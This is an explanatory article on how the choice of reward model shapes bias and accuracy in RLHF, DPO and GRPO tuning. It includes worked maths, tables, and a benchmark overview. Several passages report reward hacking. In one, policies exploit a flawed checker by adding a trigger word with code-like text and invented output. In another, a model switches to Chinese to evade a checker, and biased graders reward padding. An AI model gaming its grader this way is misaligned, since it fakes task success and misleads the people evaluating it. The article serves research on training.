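# How the Choice of Reward Model Affects Bias and Accuracy in Preference-Tuned Language Models

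## What a reward model does in preference tuning

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a chat assistant. A language model that can already answer questions writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader compares them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that was graded higher. People could do all the grading, but a training run needs far more grades than most developers can afford to buy. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called the reward model, to predict human judgments and use its predictions instead. Researchers call the language model being tuned the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying examples. The finished product is the tuned model.

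This stage is needed because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to Florida's governor, an executive order and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

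Developers fix part of this by fine-tuning the model on answers that people have written. They then use comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Comparisons also include examples of what to avoid, which the written answers lack.

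InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues describe, set the pattern for most later work. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers for a dataset of some 13,000 prompts and ranked model-written answers for a dataset of 33,000. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy answered them, and the reward model graded every answer. Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

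### Training a scalar reward model

The most common kind of reward model, called a scalar reward model, outputs one number per answer. To build one, developers start with a language model, often the same fine-tuned model that the policy starts from. They replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. This score is written $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters.

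The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). Nobody has to put a number on either answer. To get from labels to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each contestant has a hidden strength and the gap in strength fixes the odds of winning:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

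The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then searches for the $\phi$ that makes the actual labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

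Here $D$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen answer scores two points higher, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair in which the chosen answer scores two points lower, so training adjusts the reward model mostly to fix the pairs it still gets wrong.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that an absolute score therefore has no probabilistic meaning. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first prompt got the better answer. The formula also has no term for truth, helpfulness or fairness. Rewarding any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the data lowers the loss, whether that feature is correctness or length.

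Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs each. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. They also tested reward models by holding back one group of labellers at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-back group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

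### Turning scores into a tuned model

Once the reward model exists, the obvious move would be to train the policy for the highest possible score. Developers hold back from that because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

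$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before tuning. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's answers, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Too small a $\beta$ also makes overoptimization more likely, which is the stage of training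 at which the reward model's score still rises while quality by another measure falls.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, optimizes this objective by trial and error. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program subtracts the penalty. The program then compares the result with an estimate of the result the policy would typically get from that point. The update raises the probabilities of the answer's tokens if the answer did better than the estimate and lowers them if it did worse, with a cap on how far one step can go. The estimate comes from another network, the value model, which takes up memory and needs its own training.

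*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that uses less memory. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus that average. *OR Else* (2026) describes the standard version, which also divides the difference by the spread of scores within the group. In both PPO and GRPO, the size of the gap between two scores matters as well as their order.

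DPO (direct preference optimization) reaches the same objective by another road. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With beta at 0.5, for instance, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by about 7.4. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

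$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, the same for every answer to the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

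The loss is based on how far each answer's log-probability has risen above its value under the reference model. The rejected answer's rise is subtracted from the chosen answer's and the difference is multiplied by beta. The lower the result, the higher the loss. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, most strongly for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

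DPO uses no separate reward model when people have labelled the pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this setup with PPO on five preference datasets, training PPO's reward models on the same pairs that DPO used. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across eleven benchmarks. Some of this small gain may come from the new answers PPO generates during training rather than from the reward model itself.

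Much DPO training, though, uses pairs labelled by a model, which then acts as a reward model and can introduce its own errors into the training data. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers to each prompt from the model they were about to tune and scored them with the reward model PairRM. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They did this once, before training, so the method is offline. Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy throughout training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a general-purpose language model labels two new answers at every step, because human labels would cost too much.

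*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one scalar reward model, Athene-RM-8B, in several of these roles. Its raw scores were the reward in GRPO, and the answers it scored highest and lowest formed the pairs for DPO. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a win rate of 27.3% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and online DPO to 83.1%. Win rates with the same reward model differed by about 30 points depending on the algorithm, so a fair comparison of two reward models has to use the same algorithm for both.

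Best-of-N doesn't require training the policy. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Because only the selection changes, comparing reward models this way takes less compute than training a policy with each one. Ivison and colleagues make this comparison alongside full PPO runs. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

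### Kinds of reward model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) classifies reward models by their output (a number, text or both) and by whether they score answers singly or in pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs but scores one answer at a time. PairRM takes two answers and outputs a number whose sign indicates the better one. Because a pairwise model like this cannot score a single answer, it is well suited to labelling pairs for DPO but awkward to use as a reward for PPO. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls models that output both a score and a written critique "semi-scalar".

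A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. It receives the prompt, usually two answers, and instructions for judging, and its output ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes Answer-Only judges, which output the verdict directly, from Thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first. Online DPO can use the verdicts of both kinds directly as labels. For algorithms that need a number, *Reward Auditor* (2025) shows how to get one from the log-probability that the model assigns to the token "A" at the point of the verdict.

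Within each kind, reward models differ in parameter count, base model, preference data and training objective. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size up to 175 billion, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on one dataset and on a mixture of several. Raychev and colleagues varied the size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the Answer-Only judges by supervised learning on correct verdicts and the Thinking judges by GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts. As they acknowledge, their comparison of the two formats therefore also compares two training objectives. Off-the-shelf reward models tend to differ in all of these respects at once, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement in the tuned model to any one of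 them.

### Two senses of accuracy, two of bias

Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scores the answer labelled better above the other one. The 72.4% that Ouyang and colleagues report is a ranking accuracy. Task accuracy is how often the tuned model answers test questions correctly. A reward model can rank pairs of conversational answers accurately and still judge arithmetic poorly, so whether higher ranking accuracy leads to higher task accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

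Ranking accuracy also depends on whose labels count as correct. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, one 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 83.2% accuracy against labels from a 32-billion-parameter model. That larger model agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of story pairs.

"Bias" can refer to social bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people, or to style bias, a preference for surface features such as length, lists, flattery or a confident tone, whatever the content. Developers have long expected style bias in generative judges. For example, an early judging prompt that Lambert reproduces included instructions to ignore the length and order of the answers and the names of the assistants. Improving a model's other qualities does not necessarily reduce social bias. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 and somewhat less toxic, but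 Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social stereotyping.

The tuning algorithm can also change a model's style, so the reward model is not always the cause. *OR Else* cites work showing that GRPO's update rule can favour longer answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues dropped a length adjustment from their version of GRPO because of such findings.

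### One prompt, four answers, two reward models

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the policy writes four answers. A is a no with a one-sentence reason. B is a no followed by five bullet points, one of which gets the wall's length wrong. C is the single word "No". D is a confident yes. A careful labeller ranks them A, B, C, D. The scores below are invented, and each advantage is the score minus the group mean, as in the GRPO used by Lanchantin and colleagues.

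| Answer | Score from reward model 1 | Advantage | Score from reward model 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no, with a reason | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| B: no, padded, one error | 1.2 | +0.7 | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| C: "No" | −1.4 | −1.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| D: a confident yes | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The four answers form six pairs. Reward model 1 gets one pair wrong by ranking the false answer D above the curt answer C. Reward model 2 also gets one wrong, ranking the padded answer B above A. Both therefore have a ranking accuracy of five in six on this prompt, and a benchmark built from such pairs would not distinguish the two models.

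Each reward model can label a pair for DPO by taking the answers it scores highest and lowest. Reward model 1 yields A over C and reward model 2 yields B over D, so the two pairs have no answer in common. Training on A over C moves the policy towards giving reasons but provides no signal against the false answer. Training on B over D moves the policy away from the false answer and towards padding, including the wrong length.

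Best-of-four would show the user A under reward model 1 and B under reward model 2. GRPO uses all four scores, and in this example both reward models push each answer in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Reward model 1 gives the correct "No" the largest penalty, −1.9, and the false yes only −0.3. Under reward model 2, those penalties are −0.2 and −1.6.

Meng and colleagues ranked the sampled answers with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, instead of PairRM, and reported that the tuned models were significantly better.

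## How a reward model's errors pass into the tuned model

The two reward models in the Great Wall example ranked the same number of pairs correctly, but they would have trained policies to write different answers. How much of a scoring error passes into the tuned model depends on which policy would best satisfy the training objective and on how close the training run gets to that policy.

### Where the objective leads

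Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on the fact that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each answer its reference probability times exp(reward / beta), renormalised. The proof for a single prompt takes only a few lines. Call that policy $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

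Solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_r]$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. Because KL divergence is never negative, the right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$, which makes $\pi_r$ the optimum.

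Now write the reward model's score as the score a perfect reward model would give plus an error, $r = r_{\mathrm{true}} + \delta$. The exponential splits into two factors:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta} \cdot e^{\delta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without the last factor, this is the policy that perfect scores would have produced. The error multiplies each answer's weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels in the normalisation, so only differences in error between those answers matter. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting loss of true reward. Because the formula for this loss contains the same exponential factor, the paper concludes that loosening the KL penalty makes a reward model's errors exponentially more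 damaging.

A bonus for a surface feature shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reward model adds $b$ points to any answer with a bulleted list and otherwise scores answers with and without lists alike. Every answer with a list then gains a factor $e^{b/\beta}$ that the others lack:

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{after}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{after}}} = e^{b/\beta} \cdot \frac{p_{\mathrm{before}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

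If 20% of the reference model's answers contain a list, the odds of a list are 0.25. A reward bonus of 0.2 for lists, at beta 0.1, multiplies those odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds become 1.85, so about 65% of the tuned model's answers contain a list. Halving beta to 0.05 squares the multiplier and raises the share to about 93%.

| Beta | Multiplier for a bonus of 0.2 | Feature that starts at 20% | Feature that starts at 1% |
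|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% | 36% |

Whether the lists reduce task accuracy depends on how often bulleted answers are correct compared with other answers. Suppose that 50% of the reference model's bulleted answers are correct, against 70% of the others, and that the reward model's scores don't reflect the difference. The reference model then has a task accuracy of 66%. The optimum at beta 0.1 has 57%, and the optimum at beta 0.05 has 51%, although no term in the reward model penalises correct answers. The loss is smaller if the reward model detects some of the mistakes. If it therefore takes 0.15 points off every bulleted answer, the net bonus is 0.05, and the share of bulleted answers rises only from 20% to 29% at beta 0.1.

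### Two reward models, each right 90% of the time

When a reward model labels pairs for DPO, only its choices enter the data, so an error is a swapped label. Suppose people pick the better of two answers in 80% of comparisons. Reward model R reproduces the human labels but swaps a random 10% of them. Reward model S swaps every label where a short correct answer is paired with a padded wrong one, and no others. These pairs make up 10% of the data, so both reward models agree with 90% of the human labels.

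| Share of labels that favour the better answer | Human labels | Reward model R | Reward model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer against padded wrong one (10% of pairs) | 80% | 74% | 20% |
| All other pairs (90%) | 80% | 74% | 80% |

The DPO loss is lowest when the preference implied by the policy matches the labels. If a share $q$ of the labels on some kind of pair favours the better answer, the minimum lies where

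$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{better}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{worse}} \mid x)} = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With beta at 0.5, human labels would multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 16. Reward model R's labels multiply them by about 8 on every kind of pair. Reward model S's labels multiply them by 16 on most pairs but by one sixteenth on the padded ones, so on padded pairs the policy learns to favor the worse answer as strongly as it should favor the better one.

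Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out the random case in general. If people favour the better answer at rate $p$ and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being swapped, then $q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, or equivalently

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors move the learned preference closer to 50/50 but don't reverse it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues also give a corrected loss that removes the distortion on average. Under their assumptions (a known error rate and a simplified, log-linear policy), the guaranteed bound on the remaining shortfall is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as large as with clean labels, which is 1.25 times at a 10% error rate and 5 times at 40%. The correction uses the same error rate for every pair. Reward model S has an error rate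 of 0% on most pairs and 100% on the rest, so a correction set to its 10% average would be wrong for both groups. Ten times as many labels wouldn't fix S's errors either, because the policy would learn the wrong preference on the padded pairs more reliably, just as it would learn the right preference more reliably under R.

Average accuracy can't distinguish R, which misjudges a random 10% of all pairs, from S, which misjudges every pair in the tenth that contains padded answers. A benchmark could distinguish them by reporting accuracy on padded answers separately, but only if its designers had thought to check for padding. Real reward models fall between R and S. They usually prefer the same answer each time they score the same pair, so their errors aren't strictly random. The errors still behave like random ones when the misjudged pairs have nothing in common that a policy could learn.

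A similar result holds in reinforcement learning when the grader awards 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such graders, most of them programs or language models that check an answer for correctness. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it fails. If errors depend on nothing but whether the answer is right, the expected grade is

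$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r_{\mathrm{true}}$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. When both error rates are $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the same factor that appears in DPO. With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by $J$ has the same effect on the optimum as raising beta to $\beta/J$. This fits the survey's finding that random errors lower final accuracy with such a penalty and mostly slow learning without one. In one of the surveyed studies, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the grades flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean grades. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower progress.

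Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with a flawless checker raised both models' success rate from roughly 20% to 90%. The researchers then added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final success rate. Making the checker pass every answer that contained a chosen word did much more harm. Gupta and Joshi report success rates of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", against 85.6% with no added errors.

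The two words differ in the behaviour that comes with them. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum, but the model that came to include "python" in its answers did so by writing code-like text followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under correct grading, of the starting policy's answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded out before doing harm.

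Error rates did not predict these results well. A checker that passed wrong answers within some distance above or below the correct answer produced a plateau. A checker that passed them on only one side made strictly fewer errors at the start but led to a worse outcome, especially for OLMo. A checker that failed every answer in English rejected nearly all correct answers at first but only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The experimenters designed these errors for a single arithmetic task with pass-or-fail grades, so the success rates won't carry over to chat models. Patterned errors probably do more harm than random ones in chat models too, since nothing in the mechanism is specific to arithmetic.

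### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

Errors are not the only way for a reward model to fail. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce very slow progress, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The quantity that matters is reward variance:

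$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance is half the average squared difference in score between two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of such differences. If the four Great Wall answers are equally likely, reward model 1's scores for them have a variance of 1.61. Dividing those scores by ten would leave every ranking unchanged but cut the variance to 0.016.

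The simplest kind of policy makes the connection with speed visible. Give every answer its own logit, an adjustable number that rises and falls with the answer's log-probability. Leaving the KL penalty aside, policy-gradient training (the family to which PPO and GRPO belong) then changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]\big)$$

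If every likely answer scores close to the average, the bracketed term is close to zero for all of them, so the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues describe this as a flat objective landscape.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. A variance eight times smaller thus doubles the minimum time. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. It holds for any language model that picks tokens in the usual way, but the proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real runs estimate gradients from samples. The theorem does not guarantee fast progress when variance is high. For plain policy gradient, however,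 *MMR1* (2025) shows that the expected improvement per update is at least proportional to the reward variance.

Two further theorems cover only simple policies with one logit per answer. According to one, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which progress is arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate reward model under which progress is fast. Progress is fast under the inaccurate model because it scores a single good answer far above all the others, even though it gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong.

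To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping its rankings. They put all the reward models on the same scale, then used each to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, for six passes over the prompts.

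| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

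The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models even outperformed ArmoRM, which served as the measure of true reward. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations deserve little weight because they rest on half a dozen reward models, one of which the experimenters constructed to have low variance. The finding that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than an imperfect one doesn't depend on them. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the imperfect reward models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

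In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores by a constant to correct for low variance left the trends unchanged. When variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly the same score to all of its output. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first. Razin and colleagues proved a theorem of this form, then tested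 four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score of the four, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the policy when measuring a reward model's accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's current average, since training pushes such answers down anyway. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain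 stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Even this measure therefore leaves most of the differences between reward models unexplained.

### Answers the reward model never saw

Training changes the distribution of answers that the reward model has to judge, a problem known as distribution shift. Part of the effect comes from selection. The optimal tuned model favours high-scoring answers, and some answers score high because their error is positive. Suppose that errors on the reference model's answers average zero, are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 and are independent of quality. The reward model then overrates the tuned model's answers by an average of the variance of the errors divided by beta, which is 0.1 points at beta 0.1 and 0.2 points at beta 0.05.

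The errors can also grow as the answers become less familiar. In Razin and colleagues' table, the reward model trained entirely on other models' answers was the most accurate of the trained models on such answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. They found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, another name for overoptimization. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning (2022)* found a similar reversal in a simulated feeding task that involved no language model. On the data used for reward learning, a reward function trained with labelling errors was closer to the true reward than one trained without them, but it was further away in the situations that reinforcement learning then reached.

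Egashira and colleagues could follow the shift step by step because they knew the correct answer to every sum. The share of wrong answers accepted by the checker that passed near misses rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. After that, almost every attempt earned full marks and learning stalled. The evidence is less direct for graders whose errors were not introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That study compared different models rather than following one model through training, and Gupta and Joshi note that no one has yet directly measured how much fixed tests understate the problem in reinforcement learning.

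Offline DPO limits the policy's exposure to the reward model's errors because the reward model scores no new answers during training. The policy may still generalise those errors to new answers. With PPO, GRPO and online DPO, the reward model scores the policy's answers throughout training, so its accuracy on later answers matters as much as its accuracy on early ones.

### What carries over to short, imperfect training

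The shares of 65% and 93% describe the exact optimum, which real runs don't reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence and compared it with real runs on summarisation and safety tasks. PPO and GRPO stayed well below that limit at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The formula therefore predicts which features an error favours and how beta affects the pressure towards them, but not the share of answers with lists after a given number of steps.

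Best-of-N came close to the limit. When the reward model's bonus for a feature outweighs every other difference in score, the selected answer lacks the feature only if all N answers lack it. A feature found in 20% of answers would then appear in 67% of selected answers with five samples and 93% with twelve.

The optimum and the result of a short training run differ most on rare answers. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and receives an undeserved bonus of one point, with all other scores equal. At beta 0.05, its probability at the optimum would be 99.8%, but a short run would probably never sample it. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect over a limited training time, even with exact gradients. The probability threshold depends exponentially on the length of training, so the protection weakens as training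 continues.

Some reward errors help in a short training run. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the mediocre answer started out more likely than the best one. With these correct rewards, the policy first shifted its probability to the mediocre answer and stalled there. When that answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They saw a related effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier to meet at the start, giving half credit for meeting either one could leave the model meeting only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it to meet both. No such error can improve on the true reward if training reaches the exact optimum, because the policy that is optimal under the true reward scores highest on the objective by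 definition.

Reward variance matters mainly because training is short. At the exact optimum, a proportionally smaller beta would correct for compressed scores. Compression doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. The same reward model can therefore be the best choice for best-of-N but a poor one for a few passes of PPO.

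## Whether a higher-scoring reward model produces a more accurate model

The best reward model depends on the policy, the algorithm and the length of training. Few developers have the compute to train a policy with every candidate, so most choose by benchmark score, which is the reward model's ranking accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and answers.

To test whether a reward model's score predicts the tuned model's performance, experimenters measure either the tuned model's task accuracy or its win rate, which is how often a person or a language model prefers its answers to another model's. A reward model can improve one of these measures and leave the other unchanged or worse.

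### What a benchmark item looks like

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Leading models soon scored above 90%, which made them hard to tell apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with four answers per prompt, usually one right and three wrong. The reward model must score the right answer above all the others, so guessing gives 25%. If a reward model ranked the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get 0.9³, or 73%, of the prompts with three wrong answers right. Models that lead on RewardBench score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Its 1,865 prompts come mostly from unpublished conversations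 with chatbots, which keeps them separate from the tests that developers later run on tuned models.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the benchmark's rules say to decline |
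| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
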